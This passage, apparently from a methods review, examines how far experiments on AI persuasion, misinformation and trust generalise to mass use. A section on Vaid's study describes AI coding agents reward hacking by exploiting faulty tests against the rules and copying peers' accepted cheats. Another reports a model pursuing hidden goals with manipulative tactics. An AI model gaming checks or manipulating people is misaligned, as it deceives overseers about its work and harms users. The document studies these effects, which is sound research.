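Most of the persuasion experiments described so far measured people's stated opinions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what people did. Chatbots tried to persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty, in conversations of about seven minutes. To count as a signatory, a participant had to open a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. The control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral topic such as recycling. The paper's two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people.

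| | Study 1, September 2025 | Study 2, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Effect on signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Conditions compared | 15 (five models, three kinds of prompt) | 8 (persuasion strategies) |
| Correlation between effects on opinion and on signing | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between self-reported learning and effect on opinion | 0.87 | 0.85 |
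| Correlation between self-reported learning and effect on signing | −0.15 | −0.16 |

The conversations clearly led people to act. In Study 1 they also raised donations to the campaigning organization, by 8 pence on average. But the conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that studies that measure only opinion may mislead about AI's influence on behaviour.

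The two near-zero correlations are weaker evidence for this than they may seem from the number of participants, because each correlation has only one data point per condition. With 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.47 to 0.55. With 8 points, the interval around 0.18 is about −0.60 to 0.79. The true relationship could therefore be fairly strong. Sampling error in each condition's estimate also pushes the correlations towards zero. Each condition in Study 1 had only about 430 people, so its signing estimate could have a standard error of up to 2.4 percentage points.

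Comparisons between strategies are firmer, because about 1,000 people in Study 2 received each one. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue changed opinions most, as in earlier experiments, but increased signing least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies added 23.7.

The strategy with the smallest effect on opinion raised support for the petition by only 0.02 standard deviations. It must still have raised signing by more than 16.2 points, because the fact-based strategy raised signing least, by 16.2 points. In the equation above, nearly all of its effect on signing came through routes other than opinion. A company that tested the eight strategies for safety by their effect on opinion would have passed this one as almost inert.

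A likely reason is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Someone who already agrees has little left to be persuaded of, but may never have been asked to act on that view.

Signing a petition is itself a surrogate. It takes a minute or two, and these participants did it right after a conversation they were paid to have. The result makes it more plausible that a chatbot could mobilize people for more demanding or more harmful acts, but k isn't known for any of those acts.

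Attitudes and behaviour can even move in opposite directions. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* describes a field experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Their trust in news, including in the newspaper itself, fell by 0.1 standard deviations. But their daily visits to its digital content rose by 2.5 percent immediately afterwards, and after five months subscriber retention was 1.1 percent higher. Someone with only the survey data on trust would have predicted that the warning would drive readers away. One explanation is that people who trust news less in general place more value on a source they think can check it.

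### What has to happen before someone is misled

Misinformation does harm only after a system states something false and a user sees it, believes it, keeps believing it, and then acts on it or passes it on. Researchers have measured all of these steps, but mostly in separate studies with different systems and people.

A good result at one step does not guarantee a good overall result. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot and a search engine each handle 10,000 questions.

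| Step | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| False statement in the answer or top results | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| User reads it | 900 | 800 |
| User believes it | 540 | 400 |
| User still believes it a month later | 270 | 200 |
| User acts on it or passes it on | 54 | 40 |

The chatbot makes half as many false statements, and its maker could truthfully advertise that. But the chatbot misleads more people, because users read more of what it writes and are more likely to believe it.

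**Stating something false** is the easiest step to measure, because it requires no human participants. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 questions about the day's BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. The best chatbots answered more than 90 percent correctly when choosing from a list of answers, but their accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percent when they had to answer freely. Real users seldom supply a list of answers, so the free-response test has better construct validity. Neither format tests chatbots instructed to persuade, and such instructions made models less accurate in the British experiments on political opinion.

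Developers can count manipulative tactics just as they can count errors. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a count predicts influence. Its nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro involved 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and covered public policy, investments and health supplements. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, but only some versions had explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. The control group read one-sided information cards.

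In the policy conversations, the model used a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to guilt or a false sense of urgency, in 30.3 percent of its replies when it had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when it did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their beliefs, agreed to sign a petition or offered to donate. On the other topics, those instructions sometimes made the model more effective. For example, they led more people to reverse their preference between two supplements.

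Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should measure how often a model manipulates separately from how well the manipulation works. This is sound advice, but the null result doesn't rule out a modest difference. If the participants were spread evenly, each version had about 1,100 people in the policy studies, which gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points for the difference between two versions on a yes-or-no outcome. The outcome measure also doesn't isolate manipulation, because it counts everyone who changed their mind, whether the model manipulated them or gave them a good reason. The researchers acknowledge this by calling it "persuasive efficacy".

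A low rate of manipulative replies is poor evidence that a system has little influence on people. A developer might still want to limit such replies, because manipulating people is wrong even when it fails.

In most experiments, participants read a message because researchers show it to them. In ordinary use, exposure depends on what people ask. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries to see when AI answers appeared. AI answers appeared for 51 percent of health queries, 5 percent of shopping queries, and 1 percent of queries that mentioned Covid. A trial about vaccine misinformation that showed every participant an AI answer about Covid would have greatly exaggerated how often searchers saw one at the time.

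In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured exposure to AI persuasion in a field experiment. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. After five weeks, only a third of them had encountered the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 percent of the group still never encountered the subject.

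The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with an interval from zero to 0.069. A single openly persuasive conversation, given to another group at the end, moved them by 0.36. Forty percent of people never saw the hidden arguments, but that explains only part of this tenfold gap. If the arguments had no effect on those people, the average effect on the other 60 percent was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.06. The people who did see them mostly saw a few passing remarks over several weeks, which are probably less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

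Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the hidden remarks were weeks old by the final survey. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the British experiments, about 0.14 would remain after a month, and the gap would still be large but much less than tenfold.

**Believing it.** *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,004 people looked at mock search pages about debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. The table gives effects in standard deviations compared with no summary.

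| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for a related policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The summaries shifted attitudes by similar amounts in both directions, but only the one about harms detectably changed what people intended to do. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top also affected attitudes without detectably affecting intentions or policy support. So even a survey answer can be an imperfect surrogate for another given minutes apart.

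None of these outcomes measures false belief. If a summary accurately describes a health risk, a reader who becomes more worried has learned something. The experiment by Xu and colleagues shows that search summaries can influence readers, which they must do to spread misinformation, but it doesn't show that the readers were misinformed.

Trust is similarly ambiguous. In a second part of their study, Li and Aral showed 4,927 Americans answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Participants trusted the same text less when it was labelled as AI-generated. They trusted it more when it had reference links, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or broken and invented.

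Li and Aral took care over construct validity. They asked people whether each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy, and showed that the replies were consistent enough to reflect a single underlying attitude. But high trust is desirable when an answer is accurate. People trusted answers with invented references as much as answers with real ones, which is worrying because it shows they were not using the links to tell good answers from bad.

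People might learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them, but only if they find out that its answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students discussed questions with AI assistants that had been helpful, unhelpful or mixed in earlier rounds. When students received feedback after each conversation, an assistant's record affected how persuasive it was. In a second experiment without feedback, the assistants were highly persuasive whatever their record. Someone who asks about a historical date or a drug interaction often never learns whether the answer was right, so the second experiment may be closer to much ordinary use.

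To find out whether AI makes people's beliefs less accurate, researchers have to ask about claims they know to be true or false. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in Britain, who researched political topics with a chatbot or with an ordinary search. The two methods were equally effective at increasing belief in true claims and reducing belief in false ones. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that Californian voters answered in-depth questions about ballot measures better with a chatbot than with a digital voter guide. Their chatbot had access to the official guide, so the result is weak evidence about a general chatbot that draws on the whole internet.

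These results are the most reassuring in the chain, and they measure the right outcome. But they cover only people who set out to research a question, using chatbots that had not been instructed to mislead them.

Immediate gains in detecting misinformation can disappear quickly. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports an experiment in India, Singapore and the United States with a chatbot designed to correct false claims. The chatbot improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by about 0.10 standard deviations, but the improvement was gone a week later. Lasting improvement may also require people to practise without help. MIT News describes a four-week study in which 67 people were better at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help, but had become worse at it without help by the fourth week. In that study, accuracy with the chatbot was a poor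 surrogate for later accuracy without it.

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, criticize the field's reliance on attitudes measured shortly before and after a conversation. They want researchers to study lasting changes in belief, behaviour and how people look for information, as well as what users think a chatbot is. In transcripts from a well-known study of a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories, they found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive or too ready to believe official sources. An average effect can conceal this resistance, which mattered most among the people most committed to their theories.

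Part of this criticism concerns the choice of outcome, and randomized trials can address that part by following people for longer and recording what they do. Transcripts give better clues about why someone resisted, but they cannot show what that person would have believed without the conversation. Wardle and colleagues accept that randomized trials remain essential. Their point that every conversation is different is harder to address, because a trial then measures the average effect of a prompt and a model across many conversations rather than the effect of one fixed message.

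The questionnaire may also create some of the belief that the chatbot then removes. In the original conspiracy experiments, participants explained their evidence for a theory before rating how strongly they believed it. *Just the Facts* (2026) raises the possibility that explaining the evidence affects the rating, and includes a condition in which people rate their belief first. A control group that answers the same questions accounts for any drift that would have happened anyway. But if explaining the evidence temporarily strengthens people's belief, the chatbot's measured effect could include undoing that increase.

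**Acting on a claim or sharing it.** Studies of misinformation usually measure this step by asking people whether they would share a claim. Li and Aral did so, citing evidence that people's answers closely match what they actually share online. Even if they do, willingness to share is a poor guide to belief. In the three-country experiment, a static text, a set of links and the chatbot each reduced willingness to share false claims by 0.11 or 0.12 standard deviations, but only the chatbot detectably improved people's ability to recognize those claims. A reminder to be careful may make people share less without changing what they believe.

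### What a field trial of search can record

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, came much closer to ordinary use than most of these experiments. They had 1,065 Americans who searched with Google install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual. Participants knew they were in a study, but more than 95 percent in each group noticed no change or were unsure. A third group, redirected to Google's conversational AI Mode, had so many dropouts that Agarwal and Sen treat its results as exploratory.

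Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, for about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search with an Overview and 0.61 without one, a reduction of 38 percent. They clicked on no outside website in 72 percent of searches with an Overview and 54 percent of those without. Behaviour did not differ between the groups when Google had no Overview to show, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality* reports that a revised analysis puts the reduction at 39.8 percent, and that people spent about as long on websites, and returned to the search page about as often, whether or not they had seen Overviews.

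Satisfaction with Google and ratings of the quality of its information were practically the same in both groups. Nobody measured whether people's beliefs became more or less accurate. The trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), lists clicks, time, scrolling and a survey about the search experience as its outcomes. These suit the researchers' question about traffic to publishers, but they can't show whether Overviews mislead people.

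Fewer clicks could mean that readers got a correct answer sooner, or that they accepted a wrong one without checking it. Satisfaction doesn't distinguish these cases, because people who don't know they were misled have no reason to complain. OpenAI's sycophantic update had already shown that real users can approve of a product that is bad for them.

Adding a general knowledge test at the end would probably not have helped. Participants in the control group made about 98 searches each in two weeks, so each saw roughly 41 Overviews. Suppose one Overview in 20 contained a serious error and people believed half of those errors. Each person would acquire about one false belief about something they had searched for, and a quiz of 20 standard questions would almost certainly miss it. Researchers would need to ask about each person's own searches, for example through a question shown in the extension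 the next day. However, frequent questions might make people read more carefully than usual.

Researchers can instead choose the subject that participants learn about. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to learn about nutrition for eight days in their everyday surroundings, using either ChatGPT or Google without AI summaries. On a test of nine multiple-choice and four open-ended questions, the ChatGPT group did worse on average, especially on questions that required them to apply or evaluate what they had learned. Judging by participants' diaries, this may have been because ChatGPT tended to supply finished products, such as meal plans, rather than principles, and because people left it to decide which information mattered.

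This field experiment actually measured knowledge, but a low score can reflect ignorance as well as false belief. Its result also seems to conflict with the British finding that chatbots and search engines improve political knowledge equally. The two studies differed in subject, length and what they tested. The British participants judged claims they had just researched, while Mittal and colleagues also asked people to assess meal plans and create their own. A chatbot could correct people's beliefs about the claims they look up and still leave them less able to judge new ones.

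## From a small trial to mass use

A general safety claim includes a scale of use, K, but nearly every trial relies on an untested assumption that the effect on each person stays the same when millions use the system. This assumption fails if people give the system less attention, or get a worse version of it, once researchers stop supervising. It also fails if one person's use affects other people, or if campaigns, employers and governments change their behaviour when the technology becomes common.

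### Effects that shrink outside the trial

People who study how programmes spread call the loss of effect between a small study and a large rollout the "voltage effect". Some of the best figures on this come from nudges, which are small changes in how an organization presents a choice, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared 126 trials by two American government "nudge units", covering more than 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. On average, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged rose by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and 1.4 percentage points in the government trials.

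Most of that gap comes from selective publication rather than scale. In the journal version of their paper (2022), DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 percent of it, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to this selection, which small samples made worse. They estimate that researchers write up and publish only about one in ten trials that find no significant result. A small trial reaches significance only if its estimate is large, and the typical treatment group had 484 people in the academic trials, compared with 10,006 in the government ones. Most of the rest of the gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people face to face, while the government units relied more on letters and emails.

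Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2019), in *The Science of Using Science*, show that an effect can shrink when a programme expands, even if every researcher is honest and every trial is sound. Suppose ten teams test ten programmes and a government adopts the one with the largest estimate. Luck probably inflated that estimate, and the expected exaggeration grows with the number of teams. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues suggest that governments wait to adopt a programme until the probability that its effect is real reaches at least 95 percent, which would usually require replications. They group the other threats to scaling under unrepresentative participants and unrepresentative situations.

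Muralidharan and Niehaus (2017), in *Experimentation at Scale*, recommend making trials bigger in three ways. Researchers can draw participants from the whole population a policy would cover, treat a large number of them, and randomize large units such as villages instead of individuals. Only the third accounts for people's effects on one another.

This literature is mostly about benefits that disappear when a small trial expands to mass use. A harm that shrinks is good news, and a company could reasonably argue that a chatbot that did little harm to people paid to use it every day will do less to customers who use it twice a week. The argument is weaker for the heaviest users, who may spend far more time with the product than any trial requires.

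Safeguards can also become less effective at scale. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe a programme of home visits for young children that worked well in the original research. At larger scale, visits to at-risk families involved more distractions and less time on activities with the child. A companion app that refers distressed users to counsellors could have a similar problem if referrals grew faster than the number of counsellors. A trial run while the app's safeguards worked well would then understate the harm at scale.

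### The cost of starting a conversation

The obvious risk in scaling up political persuasion by chatbot is losing people's attention. The experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign would have to find people willing to do so. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to find such people in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Their survey experiments, with 10,417 participants, had found Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 about as persuasive as campaign videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points the same day and about 5 points a month later.

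The researchers then bought an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. It reached 8,253 users, of whom 102 typed at least one statement and 73 typed at least two. If two statements count as a conversation, 0.9 percent of the people reached had one. If each conversation moved opinion by 10 points, the average change across everyone reached would be 10 × 0.009, or about 0.09 points.

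Chen and colleagues also estimated what each method would cost per vote gained.

| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

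The chatbot looks cheaper than the video because the comparison assumes that far more of the chatbot's survey effect carries over to real life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest for the video and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect, which they acknowledge as a limitation. With the median answer, the video's lasting effect is 0.7 points and a vote costs about $7, between a seventh and a tenth of the chatbot's price. The $53 figure also favors the chatbot because it counts all 102 people who typed anything. Counting only the 73 conversations raises it to about $73.

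The effect of chatbots is also limited by how many people they can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so recruiting all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the Meta advertisement to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000. Chen and colleagues concluded in May 2025 that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

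Models have become more persuasive since then, according to the group's 2026 benchmark. But if only 0.9 percent of people talk to the chatbot, doubling its effect from 10 points to 20 adds 0.09 points per person reached. Getting 20 percent of people to talk to the original chatbot would raise the effect per person reached to 2 points.

That could happen without any advertising for whoever controls a popular chatbot, because people already talk to it. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025, and the number has since grown far larger. Tappin, who thinks attention is the main bottleneck in mass persuasion, also cites surveys in which many people say they use chatbots for political information and to check claims.

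The closest test of this route is the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which hidden arguments moved opinion by an average of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation. If a campaign had to advertise for such conversations and 0.9 percent of people accepted, the average effect per person reached would be about 0.003, roughly a tenth of the effect of the hidden arguments. However, the interval around the hidden-argument estimate extends down to zero.

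The 0.9 percent figure therefore applies to a campaign that has to recruit strangers. It can support a claim that outside campaigns gain little from persuasive chatbots, at least through these methods, but it is almost no evidence about what a company or government could gain if it can instruct an assistant people already use.

### Everyone treated or no one treated

The calculation so far assumes that each voter's response is independent of everyone else's. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. The participants in most AI trials live far apart and never meet, so interference rarely distorts the comparison between them. For the same reason, these trials cannot show what would happen if all of a participant's friends used the product too.

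A policy that applies to everyone raises a different question from the one a small trial answers. Offer-Westort and Dimmery (2021), in *Experimentation for homogeneous policy change*, define its effect as

policy effect = average of [Y(everyone treated) − Y(no one treated)]

where Y is a person's outcome. A small trial instead compares treated and untreated people while almost nobody else is treated. If no one's treatment affects anyone else, the two quantities are equal. To see how they come apart, let p be the share of people treated, and suppose outcomes change in a straight line as p rises:

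untreated person's outcome = β₀ + δ₀p

treated person's outcome = β₁ + δ₁p

When almost nobody is treated, p is close to zero and the trial measures β₁ − β₀. The policy effect is β₁ + δ₁ − β₀, so the trial misses δ₁, the effect that everyone else's use has on a user.

Tappin's example of a friend who is too busy with a chatbot to talk shows how much this term could matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot lowers its user's loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, but that friends answer the phone less often as chatbots spread. When everybody uses one, this raises everyone's loneliness by 0.30 standard deviations. Zero is the average loneliness in a world without chatbots.

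| Share of people using chatbots | Loneliness of non-users | Loneliness of users | Effect a trial would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Half | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Nearly everyone | +0.30 | +0.20 | −0.10 |

Every trial would find that the chatbot reduces loneliness, even though its spread would make people lonelier by 0.20. Enrolling half the country would not reveal this harm, because absent friends would hurt both groups equally and so would not affect the difference between them. A user who gave up her chatbot while her friends kept theirs would become even lonelier.

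Nobody has measured this kind of spillover from chatbots, so the example shows only that a trial could have reassuring results even if the spillover existed. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues would also have missed it. Most friends of the people who gave up AI for two weeks kept using it, so any loneliness caused by those friends' use would have remained.

Spillovers can also be helpful. A vaccine protects unvaccinated people by making their neighbours less infectious, so comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people in one town understates how much vaccination benefits the town. *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, a review of trial methods, separates a vaccine's direct effect from its indirect, total and overall effects. If someone learns from a chatbot that a rumour is false and tells her family, a trial that measures only her beliefs understates the benefit. It would also understate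 the harm if the chatbot misled her and she passed the false claim on.

### Randomizing towns as well as people

A French trial in which private agencies gave unemployed graduates intensive help with finding work shows how researchers can measure part of what an ordinary trial misses. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) describe the worry that people who got help would take jobs that others would have had.

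The researchers first drew lots to decide what percentage of eligible job seekers in each of 235 local labour markets would be offered the scheme (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100). They then drew lots within each market to choose who would get the offer. The advantage of this randomized saturation design is that it produces both untreated people whose neighbours got help and untreated people in places where nobody did.

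According to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, graduates offered the scheme were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have found long-term work after eight months than graduates in the same areas who were not offered it. But the graduates not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have found such work than graduates in areas without the scheme. The gain over areas without the scheme was therefore only about 0.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A conventional trial would have shown a gain of 2.5 points, more than four-fifths of which came from harm to the control group. The 2.5-point gap had disappeared after a year.

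The displacement estimate is not very firm. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and Crépon and colleagues could not detect any increase in displacement as the share of treated graduates rose, as one would expect if treated and untreated graduates were competing for jobs. They suggest the trial may have been too small to show it. But displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce, which fits the competition explanation. In the most competitive markets, untreated graduates were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have found long-term work than graduates in areas without the scheme.

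If a government needs only the total effect, it can use a simpler cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns whole groups to treatment or control. Comparing fully treated towns with untreated towns gives the policy effect, provided that people affect only others in their own town, an assumption called partial interference. This assumption suits the problem that Offer-Westort and Dimmery worked on at Facebook, where each user's feed was a cluster. Loading one video further ahead could slow down another in the same feed but could hardly affect a different user's videos.

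Clustering makes estimates much less precise because people in the same group tend to be alike. The usual formula multiplies the variance of an estimate by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people per cluster and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For 100 colleges with 200 students each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 11, so 20,000 students provide about as much information as 1,800 unrelated people. For saturation designs, Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2018) also proved in *Optimal design of experiments in the presence of interference* that making a design better at measuring spillovers makes it worse at detecting the average effect.

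Researchers also run such trials outside labour markets. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes one in Honduras that randomly assigned each village a share of households to treat, then randomly chose the households. The maker of a companion app could similarly assign each university a random share of new students to receive free access, then choose the students at random. If non-users were lonelier at universities where 75 percent of new students had access than where none did, the likely reason would be their classmates' use of the app.

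Even this design would measure only part of the gap. Students have friends at other universities and online, so effects would spread between clusters. Researchers would also struggle to find a university where no one uses a chatbot, so the zero group would lack only the extra access the trial provides. They couldn't randomize spillovers through national politics, because the whole country is a single cluster.

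### Institutions that respond

An expanding programme can also provoke a response from organizations that could ignore a pilot. The Kenyan trials mentioned by Deaton and Cartwright are unusually informative about this because one was under way when the national programme began. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 64 of 192 primary schools to receive an extra teacher on a fixed-term contract from a charity, 64 to receive one from the government on the same terms, and 64 to receive none. The charity's teachers raised test scores by about 0.18 standard deviations, while the government's had an effect indistinguishable from zero.

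Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Four months into the experiment, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union pay for them. The contracts were supposed to motivate teachers by making renewal depend on performance. Bold and colleagues think the dispute made the threat of losing their jobs less believable to teachers, and they found signs of this only among the government's teachers. The government also paid its teachers later and visited their schools less often, although only late pay was significantly associated with smaller gains.

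Size alone was not to blame, since the charity's teachers remained effective while the national programme expanded around them. The government also did not expand the best version of the scheme. Scores rose most, by about 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers were paid more and parents were trained to oversee them, though few schools tested that combination. The national programme paid slightly more than the trial's higher salary but did not combine it with training for parents. A company creates the same problem if it tests a cautious version of a chatbot and then launches a cheaper one, and no statistical correction to the trial will solve it.

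Expansion can also exhaust a scarce resource. After the experiment in Tennessee showed good results, California cut class sizes across the state. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues recount that the state had to hire many teachers with neither experience nor full certification, which reduced the benefit, particularly in schools with many disadvantaged pupils. Economists call such changes general-equilibrium effects, because prices, wages and the supply of workers adjust until the whole market settles again.

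In an election, rival campaigns are the institutions most likely to respond. A persuasion trial normally measures one chatbot with no opposing chatbot, but the election experiments by Lin and colleagues found that chatbots could move people towards either candidate. Suppose one campaign gets 20 percent of voters to talk to its chatbot, the other gets 15 percent, and each conversation moves a voter's opinion by 10 points towards that campaign's candidate. Ignoring any overlap between the audiences, the first campaign gains 2 points and loses 1.5, a net gain of half a point. If both campaigns reached the same number of voters, the effects would cancel out.

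Rivalry could instead increase the influence. A campaign that sees its opponent gaining has a reason to spend more, so exposure could rise well beyond what either side would have bought alone. Even if the two chatbots' effects on the vote count cancelled out, voters might still end up with more false beliefs, since models told to pack their arguments with facts often get some of them wrong. The effects can also cancel out only if the rivals have similar access, because a campaign cannot easily answer arguments that an assistant's owner has hidden in private conversations.

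### AI agents that copy one another

Interference is easier to study when the subjects are AI agents, because researchers can build a whole population and run it again under different conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code failed. The rules forbade writing code just to pass that test, and an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. Exploiting such a flaw to get a passing score is called reward hacking. Agents working alone did this 7 percent of the time.

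Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. In networks where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. A company that had tested the model only as a single agent would have had no reason to expect cheating to spread this way.

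The difference between 44 and 2 percent may overstate the influence of neighbours. Apart from the planted cheater, cheating neighbours were not assigned at random, and cheating may have been more common in some networks or rounds for other reasons. Vaid's smaller experiments give better evidence of this influence because they controlled what each agent saw. In one, agents read a record of their teammates' work in which zero, one, two or three cheats had passed the automatic check and were labelled "accepted".

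| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These results also show that assuming spillovers are linear can lead to large errors. If a researcher had tested gpt-4.1 only with one and three accepted cheats, a line through the two results would predict 82 percent cheating with no accepted cheats. The true figure was 9 percent, because the first example caused nearly all of the increase. Human spillovers could also be nonlinear. If so, measurements at universities where 50 and 75 percent of students have a chatbot would be a poor guide to a university where nobody does.

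A safeguard that works on each agent separately can also fail in a group. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped more, holding cheating in the large networks to 12 percent after three rounds instead of 30.

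Vaid's networks all ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and how far cheating spread depended heavily on the task. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, tested outside the networks, never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Mixing agents like Opus with agents more likely to copy cheats might limit the cheating, particularly if the Opus-like agents' reports reached the others before the automatic check accepted a cheat. In Vaid's team experiments, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82 percent did so when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted.

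## Changing systems, changing users and short trials

By the time a product reaches millions of people, its maker may have replaced it. Doctors can still cite CAST, a heart-drug trial that began in the 1980s, because flecainide is the same molecule and human hearts work the same way. But a two-year-old trial of ChatGPT may have tested a model that users can no longer choose. A correct result can become outdated within months, as happened when newer chatbots outperformed the campaign advertisements that an earlier one had only matched.

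### Temporal validity

Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this problem temporal validity, which is external validity when the target setting is in the future. Reweighting works only if every relevant kind of person and setting appeared in the trial, and the future may contain something new. Munger's example is censorship, which secured favourable media coverage for governments until enough people had camera phones and internet access. Reweighting older data could not have predicted this change, because nobody in the data had a smartphone.

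Researchers can reweight their old estimates if only the mix of people changes and no new kind of person appears, but they have to run the experiment again if the effect on a given kind of person changes. Munger thinks knowledge about online behaviour may now go out of date faster than academics can produce it. One of his remedies is more descriptive research, which takes fewer resources to keep current than experiments. The Pew Research Center, for instance, was surveying social media use before its relevance to politics was obvious.

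In *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) call a later version of this argument too pessimistic. They point out that much social change consists of people learning and adapting, which researchers can study. When health authorities published death rates after surgery, for example, hospitals had a reason to prefer healthier patients, and outcomes for sicker ones apparently got worse. Someone who understood the incentives could have predicted this. Their reply is more convincing about AI's users than about AI models. Researchers can track how people's skill with chatbots improves, but they can't infer what the next model will do from the incentives of the people using the current one.

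### What practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run human uplift studies, only one of whom worked at an AI company. One practitioner had planned a study around models that could run code, but found that they refused more requests after an update and that the earlier version was no longer available.

If the whole treatment group gets an update on the same day, the comparison with the control group is still fair, but it measures the effect of a changing service. Suppose a chatbot adds 0.2 standard deviations of loneliness per month before an update and nothing after it. A two-month trial with the update halfway through would measure an average increase of 0.1 per month, which is neither version's effect. If participants have different versions at the same time, the trial also violates List's condition that everyone treated must get the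 same treatment.

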